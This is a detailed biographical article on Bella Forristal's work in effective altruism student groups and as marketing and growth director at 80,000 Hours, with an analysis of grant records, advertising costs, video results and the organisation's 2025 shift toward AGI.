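# Bella Forristal's career in effective altruism and at 80,000 Hours

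## Who is Bella Forristal, and what did she do before 80,000 Hours?

Bella Forristal is Director of Growth at 80,000 Hours, a London nonprofit that offers free career advice to people who want to work on pressing world problems. Her job is to bring new readers, listeners and advisees to that advice. She joined the organisation in January 2022 from a small project that supported university students, and before that she read classics and philosophy at Oxford. Her roles, with dates where public sources give them, are:

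- 2017: enters Magdalen College, Oxford, to read classics
- Undated: works for Effective Altruism Oxford, a university group
- Undated: interns at Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start new charities
- April 2021: receives funding, with three others, for a half-time post supporting student groups
- January 2022: joins 80,000 Hours to run its marketing
- By September 2024: Head of Marketing
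- By April 2025: Director of Growth

She may have taken up the last two titles before those dates. She was Head of Marketing when she spoke to Muluzi (2024) for *Alumni Stories*, an interview series for Oxford graduates. 80,000 Hours called her Director of Growth in a job advert, *80 000 hours is hiring for an engagement specialist*, and its *Author archive* lists the same vacancy under April 2025. She still held that title on its staff page, *Meet the team*, in November 2026.

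### Effective altruism, its student groups and 80,000 Hours

Effective altruism (EA) is a set of ideas, and a community, about finding the ways to use time and money that do the most good, and acting on them. The student society at Imperial College Union says on its *Effective Altruism* page that some problems are "far more pressing than others" and some solutions enormously more effective, so a person who chooses carefully can achieve much more with the same effort. Its examples are malaria in poor countries, factory farming, pandemics and advanced AI whose goals conflict with those of people. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introduction to Effective Altruism*, a syllabus for newcomers, people in EA tend to agree that the community should spread its resources over several problems, partly because nobody is sure which matters most, but they disagree about how to divide those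 resources.

Much of the community's recruitment happens at universities. A student group typically holds talks, a discussion course for beginners and regular dinners. In autumn 2021, the group at Georgia Tech had 34 people on its introductory course, according to *September-December 2021*, a report by Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues on grants to such groups. Community building means starting, supporting or enlarging these groups, and some people are paid to do it. The main support body is the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and helps hundreds of local groups, according to its *Join our team* page.

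Funders had a reason to prefer students. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, ran a survey on what had brought useful people into the field. EA groups ranked between second and fourth on several measures of impact, ahead of many EA organisations and popular pieces of writing, and on one measure university groups accounted for 65 to 75% of the groups' total. This is a decent argument for having student groups, but a weaker one for any particular way of supporting them, the work Forristal and her colleagues later took on.

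80,000 Hours grew out of the same student scene. It was founded by Benjamin Todd and the Oxford philosopher Will MacAskill, and Todd ran it as it grew from a lecture into a student society and then an organisation with paid staff. It is named after the number of hours in a working life (about 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). It publishes a career guide, a podcast and videos, runs a job board, advises people individually and helps employers find candidates. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that it had narrowed its main focus to the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Its remit was therefore wider when Forristal began reading its work as a student than it is now that she works there. On 1 April 2025, 80,000 Hours left Effective Ventures, the charity that had housed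 it, and became two UK entities, each with its own board.

### Oxford

Forristal told Muluzi that she chose Oxford partly because few universities teach classics and partly because the course there takes four years. She had no idea what she wanted to do with her life and liked having an extra year to work it out. According to her 80,000 Hours staff profile, her studies included philosophy, and she had a particular interest in ethics and non-human animals.

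Forristal found the answer to her question outside her degree, when she met students from the local effective altruism group. She was already thinking a good deal about philosophy, and they were asking what their ethical views implied for their own careers. Ethics discussions in her course had often felt abstract, but the group intended to act on its conclusions, and she called meeting its members "a kind of wake-up call". They often mentioned the 80,000 Hours website, so she started reading its research and articles. She liked the organisation but did not apply for a job there, because she thought she had nothing to contribute as a student.

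Forristal says she does not directly use the classical languages or literary analysis from her degree in her work, but she does use skills she learned from its exams and tutorials. She says the three-hour exams taught her to write quickly about complex topics, and the tutorials taught her to break down a question on her own and try different approaches to it. These recollections come from an interview for the university's alumni pages about three years after she graduated, so they are better evidence of what she values in her education than of how it affected her.

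At some point Forristal moved from attending the group to helping run it. On the EA Forum, the community's main discussion site, she lists community building for EA Oxford among her past work, but gives no dates or job title. The best description of her position comes from EA Cambridge, which called her "an EA group leader in Oxford" when advertising a talk she was to give at St John's College. The talk was to cover the core ideas of effective altruism, what people in the movement were working on and how students could join. The notice doesn't give a year.

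The events page for Effective Altruism Oxford lists 118 past events, including a lecture on the evolution of sentience at Forristal's old college and a talk on charitable giving at Exeter College. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) reports a $31,000 grant to rent a central venue for seven weeks, so that the group could hold all its events there at one time of the week, in the hope that people would stay and talk. It is unknown whether Forristal still worked for the group by then.

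Even less is public about her internship at Charity Entrepreneurship. Since 2019, the organisation has run a yearly programme that trains founders and launches around five charities a year, according to Daniel and colleagues, who funded its 2022 round. Forristal mentions the internship briefly in her Forum profile, but she doesn't say when it took place or what she did there, and no other public source gives these details.

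### The 2021 grants

The record is much fuller from spring 2021, because the EA Infrastructure Fund, which explained its decisions publicly, funded Forristal's next job. The fund supports projects that build up the effective altruism community. According to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), it considered 58 applications in its first round of 2021 and made 26 grants worth about $1.2 million, with a payout date of 2 April. One of the grants, for $84,000, went to Emma Abele, James Aung, Bella Forristal and Henry Sleight.

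The grant covered 12 months of salaries for a team that would develop "resources and programs to encourage university students to pursue highly impactful careers". Abele and Aung were to work full-time and Forristal and Sleight half-time, the equivalent of three full-time posts. If the whole grant had gone on salaries, it would have provided $28,000 per full-time post. A four-year course that began in 2017 would have ended in the summer of 2021, so Forristal was probably still a student when the fund paid the grant. This may be why her post was half-time, although the fund gave no reason.

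Buck Shlegeris, the fund manager who wrote up the decision, had two main arguments for it. The first was that he thought Abele and Aung were energetic and entrepreneurial, and he trusted them to pick good projects. Abele had run the EA group at Brown University and Aung the one at Oxford, and both groups had a reputation for being among the most successful anywhere. Aung had also helped develop a career mentoring programme for students, and Abele had run a projects programme across several colleges.

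Shlegeris also argued that student groups should be able to draw on many competing services, such as travelling speakers with very good introductory talks, ready-made material for workshops and events, and direct support for the people who run groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism was already hiring for this kind of work, but he thought the task was important enough for many teams to try different approaches at the same time.

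Forristal comes up only once in this reasoning, as the person who would be responsible for the travelling talks. Shlegeris did not discuss her record or Sleight's, and the fund's summary of the grant mentioned only Abele and Aung when it praised the team's history. The award is good evidence that experienced organisers wanted to work with her, but little evidence of her own abilities.

The grant was meant to pay for talks like the one she was due to give in Cambridge, but without a date there is no way to connect the two. There is no public list of her talks and no count of the students who heard them.

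Shlegeris also wrote down how he would judge a request for more money. He would find out whether people who ran student groups had found the team particularly helpful, and whether the material it had produced was good. These checks are sensible for a young project and easy to do, but they measure how satisfied organisers were, and the grant was meant to change what students did with their careers. The team could have passed by being popular with organisers, even if no students had changed their plans.

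A separate grant of $55,200 went to Abele and Aung for a summer project in Oxford. It would cover travel and stipends for about ten people who worked on student groups and would live together there. Shlegeris expected them to get to know one another and trade ideas about running groups. He thought newer groups would benefit most, because their organisers would spend a summer with experienced ones. He said Forristal and Sleight would not be directly involved, although the fund's list of highlights combines the two grants and presents the $139,200 total as an award to all four.

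### From the Student Career Team to the Global Challenges Project

By the end of the summer the four were called the Student Career Team, and Daniel and colleagues reported a further $105,318 for it. Most of this was for expansion, and about $10,000 covered an overspend on the summer project. Shlegeris wrote that there was "solid evidence that the summer program produced a lot of value", but he did not give that evidence, and the fund had by then switched to shorter reports to save its managers' time. His assessment was of the summer program, in which Forristal had no direct role.

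The team then changed its name to the Global Challenges Project. Between September and December 2021 the fund gave it another $174,000, for the salaries and expenses of student groups it managed and for its core staff, which brought the four grants to $418,518. Daniel and colleagues listed its achievements up to that point: the Oxford summer, advice and other services for university groups, and taking over EA Books Direct, a book giveaway scheme. They described the project as "led by Emma Abele, James Aung, and Henry Sleight".

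Forristal isn't named there, but the 80,000 Hours staff page describes her as "part of the co-founding team". She was one of the four people on the first grant, before the project had its final name, which is enough to make her part of a founding team but doesn't mean she was leading the project at the end of the year. By the fund's payout date for that period, 31 January 2022, she had already started at 80,000 Hours. It isn't clear from public accounts whether she had stepped back earlier in the autumn or had never been one of the leaders.

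She told Muluzi that after graduating she worked with friends on a project that tried to build on what 80,000 Hours was doing, and that 80,000 Hours approached her six months in. She did not name the project, but the people, purpose and timing all fit this one. If so, she left before the original 12-month grant ran out.

She also described a mistake from her first year after university. She had decided to give "110%", which she had not done as a student, and began working until nine in the evening. This went well at first and brought her recognition, but she could not sustain it, and she noticed too late how bad it was making her feel. She regretted not setting a date to review the experiment, because without one it became a habit. That year included both the student project and her first months at 80,000 Hours, and she did not say in which of them she worked the long hours.

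The Global Challenges Project continued after she left, and at some point won a $687,589 grant from Open Philanthropy for another summer programme for group leaders and a mentoring scheme. It came to specialise in three-day workshops on AI safety and biosecurity for participants from around the world. When its leaders left for other jobs, Kairos, which also runs a research mentoring programme and supports student groups, took it over. Topaz, who announced the move, expected workshops to resume in March or April 2026.

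## What did she build as 80,000 Hours' marketer in 2022 and 2023?

80,000 Hours had no marketing team when Forristal arrived from the student project in mid-January 2022. It had moved a staff member into an outreach post in 2020, but this did not work out and they left the role. In mid-2021 it decided to hire someone new. Its *Open position* (2021), an advert from that July, was for a marketer who would be "the founding member of our marketing team" and might later become its head. 80,000 Hours would also consider someone more senior who could lead marketing from the start.

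Forristal had no background in marketing. She told Muluzi that she pointed this out and suggested that 80,000 Hours could surely hire someone with experience. It weighed her application against the others and chose her, a decision she found "pretty crazy at the time".

She spent her first months on small pilots. By May, the newsletter was on track to grow at four times its earlier yearly rate, so 80,000 Hours decided to spend more and enlarge the team. Forristal ran a hiring round and made two hires, who started at the end of November 2022 and in February 2023, so she was the only person working on marketing for nearly all of 2022. She described this work in an EA Forum post, *80,000 Hours has been putting much more resources into growing our audience* (27 February 2023), where she wrote that she was now acting as head of marketing. She was therefore in that role at least 19 months before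 the Oxford interview that gave it as her title.

In 2022 the organisation also set up the marketing programme, a unit within the website team. The programme raised its own money because marketing had become a large part of total spending and used money very differently from the rest of 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy gave $3 million for marketing in June 2022, according to its grant page *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2022)*, and another $2.4 million in October 2023.

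When a reader asked whether 80,000 Hours would do more for people with little money, Forristal replied that she handled only outreach and promotion while others wrote the content, and passed the question to a colleague. Her name does appear on a few articles, including two long profiles of global problems listed in the 80,000 Hours author archive, one on wild animal suffering (September 2022) and one on biological catastrophes (March 2023). The archive doesn't specify what she contributed to either, so it is weak evidence against her statement that others wrote the content.

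### From an advert to a new career

Forristal wanted more outreach for several reasons. 80,000 Hours believed its advice already changed careers at a reasonable cost, and it was the largest single source of people joining the EA community. Yet 80,000 Hours (2022) noted in the advert for her hiring round that about 90% of US college graduates had never heard of effective altruism. Advertising also needs little staff time, so outreach could grow quickly with more money.

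The plan followed a marketing funnel, the series of stages between first hearing of something and acting on it. A student might hear about 80,000 Hours from a YouTuber, visit the website and join the newsletter, perhaps to get a free book. The newsletter regularly links to new articles and advice, which some subscribers use, for example by applying to speak to an adviser. A few eventually change their career plans. This happens about two years after first contact on average, so very few people who arrived through the 2022 campaigns could have changed their plans by the time Forristal wrote her post.

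Sponsored mentions on YouTube channels, podcasts and other newsletters were the biggest source of growth, and one of them brought in about 18,000 subscribers. The digital adverts ran on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google search. Most targeted students and graduates of top English-speaking universities, because 80,000 Hours believed its advice had been most useful to them, but some went to a much broader audience. Forristal also advertised the podcast on listening apps and tested small changes to the website.

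New subscribers could choose a free copy of *Doing Good Better*, *The Precipice* or the organisation's own 2016 career book, which made up over half of the orders. Madhav Malhotra, a reader, was surprised that the books cost more than the adverts and asked why she sent physical copies. She replied that most of the value probably came from people reading the books, and that the incentive to visit the site was a bonus. She thought people were much more likely to read a book that arrived in the post. She also recalled older, smaller-scale data in which the vast majority of people never redeemed their codes for free ebooks, but she could not find the figures and told readers not to rely on them.

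She judged much of this work by newsletter sign-ups, because they were easier to count than later outcomes and because subscribers would get regular reminders of the advice. Subscribers had also spent about twice as much recorded time on the website as other visitors. Jakub Kraus objected that this could be because people who already spend a lot of time on a site are more likely to subscribe. Forristal agreed that this was part of the reason, but said that visits jumped on pages the newsletter linked to. The jumps are good evidence that the newsletter sends people to the site, but they don't show how much more a person reads because of subscribing. The doubled reading time is therefore a poor guide to what a sign-up is worth.

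### What the money bought

The marketing programme spent $2.65 million in 2022, up from about $120,000 spent on marketing in 2021. Most of this went on free books ($1.04 million), sponsored creators ($910,000) and digital adverts ($338,000). About 167,000 people subscribed to the newsletter in 2022, up from 30,000 the year before.

That works out at about $16 per new subscriber. Some of those people would have signed up without any adverts, so it is fairer to compare the extra money with the extra subscribers. Spending rose by $2.53 million and the number of new subscribers rose by 137,000, which is about $18 per extra subscriber. Marketing may not have caused the whole increase, because 80,000 Hours had also improved the sign-up prompts on its website in late 2021, before Forristal started.

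The newsletter also lost readers. 80,000 Hours later reported 170,725 subscribers at the end of 2021 and 279,037 at the end of 2022, a net gain of about 108,000. If both sets of figures are right, about 59,000 subscriptions ended during the year. Some must have belonged to long-standing readers, because the list had also shrunk in 2021, when there was very little marketing.

The cost per subscriber matters much less than what share of subscribers go on to change careers. Forristal did not publish that share, so the rates below are invented and only show how much depends on it.

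| Extra subscribers who change career (hypothetical) | Career changes among 137,000 | Cost of each change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,370 | about $1,850 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 137 | about $18,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 | about $185,000 |

The rate depends largely on what Forristal called inclination, meaning how likely a new reader is to eventually change career plans to work on a pressing problem. Suppose that one in ten new subscribers is inclined, that one in 100 of those changes career, and that nobody else does. Each change then costs about $18,500. If only one in 50 subscribers from a broader campaign is inclined, the cost rises to about $92,000, even though each subscriber costs the same as before.

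Forristal raised this problem herself. Almost all her measures suggested that people who came through marketing were "significantly less inclined" towards the advice, on average, than people who found it in other ways. She argued that the work was still worthwhile as long as a good proportion of the new readers were highly inclined, and said that the organisation's internal calculations, which she did not publish, allowed for the difference.

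80,000 Hours can accept quite a high cost because it values career changes highly. In a fundraising post from December 2023, it estimated that an average plan change was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to the world over a person's lifetime. On that estimate, even the last row of the table might roughly break even. But the estimate covers plan changes from all of the organisation's work, and plan changes by less inclined readers could well be worth less.

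### Evidence that readers acted on the advice

Since the 2022 readers were so new, Forristal's best evidence came from an older experiment. 80,000 Hours had run small social media adverts in 2017. Eighteen months later, 70 people who had first found the organisation through those adverts answered yes when asked whether their career plans had changed "in any way" because of 80,000 Hours. At least one had switched to a career the organisation was especially excited about. This shows that an advert can start a career change, but Forristal did not give the adverts' cost or how many people saw them, so the table can't include a rate for them. The question was also very broad, and relied on people's own view of why their plans had changed.

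The organisation's 2022 user survey roughly shows how much a stricter test would remove. Vaidehi Agarwalla quoted its results in the comments on *80,000 Hours two-year review* (2023). In the survey, 1,021 respondents said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, but only 266 had taken a different job or course that they had at least a 30% chance of not taking otherwise. Staff considered 19 of these cases the most impressive. If the 70 people from 2017 were similar, about 18 would pass the stricter test and one or two would be in the top group, which fits her "at least one". The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison is rough.

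Through conferences, surveys and interviews, Forristal had also come across several people who had found 80,000 Hours through its recent marketing and seemed likely to switch careers. She gave no details because she didn't have their permission. When Yonatan Cale asked what she was measuring that made her think the marketing led people into high-impact jobs, she mostly referred him back to this evidence.

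In a new survey about the books, 89% of recipients said they had read at least some of their book and 38% said they had read all of it. She warned that both figures were probably too high, because respondents may not be typical and may overstate how much they have read. A week later, she estimated from the same unfinished analysis that recipients had spent at least tens of thousands of hours reading. The website averaged about 8,000 hours a month, so the books may have added a lot of reading time that the usual statistics missed.

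80,000 Hours (2023) reported that time spent on its website fell by 20% in 2021 and rose by 38% in 2022, after the increase in marketing. Cillian Crosson pointed out that time on the site was therefore only about 10% above its 2020 level, although the marketing budget had grown about twentyfold. Forristal replied that spending had not risen until the second half of 2022. Reading time in that half was 59% higher than in the same period of 2021 and 50% higher than in the same period of 2020.

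She accepted that this was still far less than the growth in spending, and gave more reasons for the gap. She had been trying to reach new readers, who were less interested on average, and had made almost no effort to get existing readers to read more. Old articles lose traffic as they age, and the pandemic had made 2020 an unusually good year. Her colleague Arden, who managed the web team, added that an article about COVID-19 had gone viral that year and that the site had published little new writing in 2021.

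These are good reasons not to use 2020 as the baseline, but the extra reading still wasn't cheap. According to the later figures, reading time on the website rose by about 33,000 hours between 2021 and 2022, or about $77 of extra marketing spending per added hour. Excluding the full cost of the books lowers this to about $45.

### Risks and objections

Forristal listed four ways the outreach might do harm. The community could grow too fast, lose what made it distinctive and have nothing useful for its new members to do. Repeated adverts could annoy people and put them off the community's ideas. A poor first explanation could make someone less open to a better one later, which she called "idea inoculation". Finally, the adverts could keep the community narrow, because the audiences most likely to subscribe often resembled its existing members. Many of her most successful sponsorships had been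 with channels, such as science and engineering ones, whose viewers were mostly men.

On growth, she answered that without work like hers, the community would probably grow far more slowly than was ideal. She called this "not obviously right" and gave no estimate of the ideal rate. On first impressions, she answered that nobody could ever be sure they had found the best way to present the ideas, and that waiting had downsides too.

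Peter Wildeford asked how she would monitor these risks. She planned to follow data on the community's growth, use the organisation's annual survey to track who its readers were, test messages, and interview users. Annoyance was the hardest to study, because people who are fed up with an organisation rarely answer its questions. She had surveyed people about some adverts that ran very often, but did not trust the results much because the sample was small and biased.

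The objection about demographics was harder to answer. A commenter called MHR described a loop in which a community that looks uniform puts off people who don't fit, so recruiters get better results from the usual audience and go back to it. Forristal had already conceded that she had not so far prioritised diversity over the number of new readers. She had considered the make-up of each creator's audience, tried a few campaigns with narrower targeting, and planned to investigate further in 2023. Because she judged so much by sign-ups, she had a continuing reason to go back to the audiences that subscribed most readily.

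Another reader, geoffrey, raised social class. He had benefited greatly from the advice, but found that it offered little to people without money or impressive qualifications. Arden replied, through Forristal, that most of the advice was for people who had or planned to get a degree, because 80,000 Hours thought it could help them most. She acknowledged that it might be unintentionally alienating working-class readers. Another commenter, quinn, who had started reading about these ideas while delivering food by bike, had never felt excluded and thought the neglect of older people was the bigger problem.

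### The dip of early 2023

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its foundation had been expected to become one of effective altruism's largest funders, and 80,000 Hours had presented its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as a model for one of its recommended careers. Almost a year later, AnonymousEAForumAccount (2023) argued in *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* that activity across the community had worsened since the bankruptcy. The EA Newsletter, for example, had gone from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150.

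Forristal replied the next day, on 18 October 2023, that the figures from 80,000 Hours looked better. Website visits, new subscribers, podcast listening and applications for advice had dipped in the first half of 2023 but had recovered by the third quarter. She thought it plausible that FTX was an important cause of the dip. Her other two explanations were that growth in late 2022 had been so unusually high that some fall was likely, and that 80,000 Hours had spent "very little on marketing" in the last quarter of 2022 compared with the rest of that year and 2023.

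The second of these doesn't fit easily with what she had written in February. She reported then that the same quarter brought a record 1.98 million website visitors, and said internal data made her confident that this was due to outreach rather than the heavy media coverage of effective altruism at the time. But by her later account, there was very little spending on outreach that quarter.

Both statements could be true if marketing works with a delay. She had told Crosson that spending rose in the second half of 2022, so most of the money was probably spent between July and September. People keep watching a sponsored video for months, and new subscribers keep getting newsletters, so that money could have raised traffic in the last quarter. The lack of new spending would then have reduced traffic in early 2023.

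Forristal did not make this argument, and the delayed effect would have to be large. The 1.98 million visitors equal about 43% of the visits 80,000 Hours later reported for all of 2022, though the two counts may not match exactly. FTX also collapsed in the middle of that quarter, and visits to the homepage of effectivealtruism.org, the community's introductory website, almost doubled between October and November. Media attention is therefore a serious alternative explanation, and the data she used to rule it out is not public. Her claim that outreach increased newsletter sign-ups has much better support.

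AnonymousEAForumAccount agreed that 80,000 Hours had done better than the other organisations, edited the post to say so, and suggested that 80,000 Hours' advertising might be the reason. Forristal thought so too, since her team of three was, as far as she knew, the largest outreach team at any single EA organisation. But she thought the community as a whole had returned to normal growth, while AnonymousEAForumAccount thought its growth had stopped or reversed. Another commenter, Jason, added that public interest in AI risk had surged in 2023, so flat figures could hide a loss. Forristal conceded that some of the data fitted AnonymousEAForumAccount's view better than hers.

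### What later reviews found

80,000 Hours has since published several judgements of its marketing, but none separates out the results of the 2022 spending. In the comments on its two-year review, 80,000 Hours said that marketing seemed "significantly less cost effective per dollar" than its other work, though not necessarily per member of staff. This is roughly what one would expect, since the programme spent $2.65 million with one employee for most of the year.

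In the December 2023 fundraising post, 80,000 Hours called changes in marketing spending the biggest predictor of changes in website reading time over the previous couple of years. It had not spent dramatically more in 2023 than in 2022, and was still investigating whether further spending was worth it. It estimated that plan changes come one to four years after the main year people use its services, so most plan changes from the 2022 campaigns should have happened by the end of 2026.

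The newsletter had grown to 428,532 subscribers by the end of 2023, and 80,000 Hours gave away another 45,459 books that year, almost as many as in 2022. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported that results had generally met or exceeded its expectations, but that an analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested its adverts were not attracting promising users as cheaply as it wanted. The review covers $4.8 million spent on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships after 2022, so it is only indirect evidence about Forristal's first year, though she used the same main channels then.

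## How did her job change between 2024 and 2026?

Forristal went from Head of Marketing to Director of Growth sometime between September 2024 and April 2025. 80,000 Hours did not give a more exact date. Over the next year and a half, her work shifted from adverts towards video and a book.

Forristal's new title came with a wider role, covering at least marketing and oversight of the video programme. In August 2024, she told an applicant who asked about titles that staff could negotiate theirs, but that only directors could use "director" and only people leading a programme could use "head of". As a director she kept the marketing team, and by March 2026 she was also managing Chana Messinger, the head of video, as she mentioned in the comments on Messinger and Floyd's *New Video* (2026).

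### Hiring in 2024

In July 2024, 80,000 Hours published three job adverts under Forristal's name, for a head of marketing (her own job), a marketer and a head of video. Her team had shrunk from three people in October 2023 to two, herself and Nik Mastroddi. She said the new head of marketing should decide the team's longer-term direction, but if she couldn't find one and stayed in the role, she would probably keep the team at about three people.

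That August she held a public question session on the EA Forum with Huon Porteous, who was hiring career advisers. She thought such a session might have made her more comfortable applying for ambitious jobs when she was about to graduate. She told candidates that her previous hiring round had involved three written questions, a paid four-hour work test, an interview and a three-day trial in the office. She hoped to make offers by mid to late September.

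Some of the questions were about whom she would hire. A reader called Vincent, who had done a lot of recruitment, said that £58,000, the salary for a marketer with no experience, could hire someone excellent outside London. Forristal replied that people in the office absorbed the team's culture and added to it, though she was "somewhat unsure" this was the right attitude and accepted remote applicants. Another person, who had done marketing for industries such as gambling and knew little about effective altruism, worried that this ruled them out. Forristal said it would be a mistake to exclude such people, but that experience of community building was useful and the strongest candidates would be really excited about the mission.

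The first two traits on her list for the head of marketing were a strong interest in effective altruism or in having a large positive impact, and strong judgement. She treated marketing experience as a bonus, much as 80,000 Hours had when it hired her. This opened the job to more people, but the first trait still narrowed the search, because few people who cared a lot about effective altruism were also looking for a marketing job, preferably in London.

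In December 2025 Forristal wrote that she had "failed to hire despite hundreds of hrs of effort in 2024", in a comment on *EA orgs overhire comms and underhire growth*, an EA Forum post by the marketer Anna Pitner (2025). Pitner asked whether the candidates had lacked the right skills or the role itself had been too constrained. Forristal almost certainly meant the marketing posts, because 80,000 Hours did find a head of video, Messinger, who started in February 2025. Two months later, Forristal and Mastroddi were still the only people on the growth team.

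### The 2025 turn towards AI

By then 80,000 Hours had decided to put nearly all its new effort into risks from AI, which it had ranked as its top problem since 2016. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and wanted to help people influence it before laws and norms were in place. 80,000 Hours and its chief executive, Niel Bowerman (2025), announced the change on the EA Forum on 20 March, and the website has a more permanent version, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). In early 2026 80,000 Hours changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade" and said it now considered 2030 to 2035 more likely than any earlier date.

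80,000 Hours would keep its old articles online, but it would publish very little new work on problems unrelated to AI and do "little to no" research into careers outside it. It would also do less to build the effective altruism community. It called the decision a bet that might not pay off, and acknowledged that the change would leave other causes more neglected.

In April 80,000 Hours advertised for an engagement specialist to work under Forristal, and the advert reflected the change. The new person would help spend about $3 million a year on outreach and needed to be committed to reducing risks from advanced AI, though they didn't have to know much about the subject yet. The audience was still the one 80,000 Hours had been trying to reach for years, "talented, ambitious, altruistic 18–35 year olds".

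Someone asked her anonymously whether the specialist would concentrate on these young people or on professionals with useful skills, such as machine learning engineers and lawyers. She answered "some of both". A fairly high share of new outreach would go towards people well suited to work on AGI, but she wanted to keep the existing methods that worked, and there were still easy gains to be made among the usual readers. She also expected somewhat more ordinary results after a big change, because 80,000 Hours had been unusually valuable to one kind of person and its staff had only hypotheses about why.

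This is a good argument against dropping a successful audience too quickly, but a weaker guide to which audience is best now, because the earlier success came from helping people into careers on many problems and the new aim is narrower. Forristal said she might change her mind if the website became unsuitable for people with no prior interest in AI, but she thought this was unlikely in the near term.

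### Fewer adverts

Much of the job as advertised soon disappeared. After the disappointing analysis of its adverts in the second quarter of 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to reduce marketing spending from about $3 million in 2024 to about $1 million a year. It kept the free books and cut social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships. The marketing team would instead help the podcast and web teams grow, try to reach Chinese students in English-speaking countries, and put more into content that people find without an advert, starting with video.

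In her comment to Pitner that December, Forristal gave three reasons for not spending more on digital marketing:

1. Her team had too few people to plan and run campaigns.
2. Feedback was slow, because it can take years for someone to change career.
3. Some evidence suggested that digital marketing was less likely than other kinds of outreach to find the people who would most love the advice.

The third reason matters most, since it would still apply if she had a full team. It also fits the 2025 analysis, but the slow feedback makes that analysis less certain. Many people who first saw an advert in 2024 would not have had time to change career by mid-2025, so 80,000 Hours must have relied partly on earlier signs of who was promising.

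Pitner suggested another explanation, which is that large advertising budgets eventually bring diminishing returns, and it then makes sense to move money into channels whose results are harder to measure. 80,000 Hours did roughly this when it moved towards video, but Pitner was offering an intuition and had no figures from the organisation.

In its *Half-year update* (2026), 80,000 Hours named the advertising cuts as the main cause of slower newsletter growth and fewer website visits in the second half of 2025.

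It is less clear how much reading and listening they produced. In its April 2025 advert, 80,000 Hours claimed a 6.5-fold increase in the hours people spent on its content since it began investing heavily in growth in 2022. In the review it published that September, it reported only a 30% rise between 2022 and 2024, but it left out most of the time that came from paid marketing. If that omission explains the gap, much of the larger increase may have been time spent on the promotional material itself.

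### AI in Context

80,000 Hours' video work grew out of Forristal's marketing team, which had made a successful series of videos about pressing problems. In mid-2024 the organisation decided to start a separate video programme, and Forristal then ran the search for its head. In December 2025 she wrote in *Bella's Quick takes* (2025), a thread of her short Forum posts, that she had "helped get started" the programme's YouTube channel, AI in Context. That seems a fair description, since Messinger runs the programme, Aric Floyd presents the videos, and Phoebe Brooks directs and edits them.

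Messinger and Floyd (2025), in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, introduced the channel that July with a video about AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. The second video, in October, was about an incident in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, published these results:

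| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The team had expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. By March 2026, it had passed 10 million, and the second had passed 3 million. That month, the channel released a third video, on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

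Early view counts predicted these totals poorly. When a Forum reader thought the second video had started slowly, Forristal replied that it had 9,800 views after eleven and a half hours, compared with 7,000 for the first at the same age (*All of Bella's Comments + Replies*). The second video eventually got less than a third as many views as the first.

The value of the viewing is much harder to estimate. Messinger estimated that an hour of it was worth between a third and a 300th of an hour spent reading the website. Viewers are less likely than readers to belong to the target audience and probably pay less attention, though they are also less likely to have found 80,000 Hours some other way. On these estimates, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between about 33 cents and $33 for the first video, and between about $1.17 and $117 for the second.

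For comparison, the extra website reading that followed the 2022 marketing cost roughly $45 to $77 an hour, depending on whether the free books count. The first video looks cheaper even on the most pessimistic estimate, and the second looks cheaper on most estimates. But the range of estimates for the videos is a guess, and neither comparison measures career changes. When a reader called Stien asked what the team was trying to achieve and how it measured this, Messinger replied that the team had no final measure yet and didn't know how much impact it was having.

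### The Substack and the book

80,000 Hours credits Forristal with writing its September 2025 post announcing a Substack newsletter. The byline is good evidence that she helped launch the newsletter, but not that she edits it or writes for it regularly.

Her part in the organisation's 2026 book is much better documented. *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good* is a new edition of the career guide, published by Penguin Random House. Benjamin Todd, who wrote it, spent most of a year on the revision. In early 2026 the marketing team worked mainly on preparing the launch. The team had already compared cover designs in tests, and Forristal had commented on which jokes in the cartoons were funnier.

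She announced the book on 24 March with the organisation's Forum account. In *80,000 Hours is coming to bookstores in May*, Forristal and 80,000 Hours (2026) wrote that a self-published 2017 edition had reached about 60,000 readers and that Penguin hoped to reach about 200,000 within two years. They asked supporters to order early because most bestseller lists count advance orders as first-week sales, and a place on a list brings more attention from shops and journalists.

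A month before the book's publication, Forristal and 80,000 Hours described a more ambitious goal in *If this had been published a decade earlier…* (2026). They wanted the book to join the few career guides that people recommend for decades, such as *What Color Is Your Parachute?*, and so make it normal to consider how much good a job does. They asked for help from journalists, newsletter writers and local group organisers.

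Forristal also asked Forum readers to criticise the cover, which has a pie chart that looks like a clock. Tobias Häberli thought it was much nicer than the original, but said that without context he might not know whether the book was about choosing a career or managing time.

The book fits rather awkwardly with the turn towards AI because, despite new material on AI, it is still a general introduction to choosing a career that does good. 80,000 Hours went ahead in 2025 because the text was nearly ready, a book deal was in place, and the organisation expected the book to reach more people and get them thinking about the impact of their careers. Some people suggested calling it "20,000 Hours", in case AGI arrives soon. The launch team answered that the name was well known, short timelines were not certain, and the central idea would hold either way. They said an entirely new book about careers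 in the age of AI might have been more popular but would have taken about four times as long.

On launch day, Forristal called the book "possibly one of the biggest opportunities for EA-per-se growth" in some time. This hope was surprising because the organisation had decided to do less to build the EA community, though a reader who arrives through a general book could still end up working on AI.

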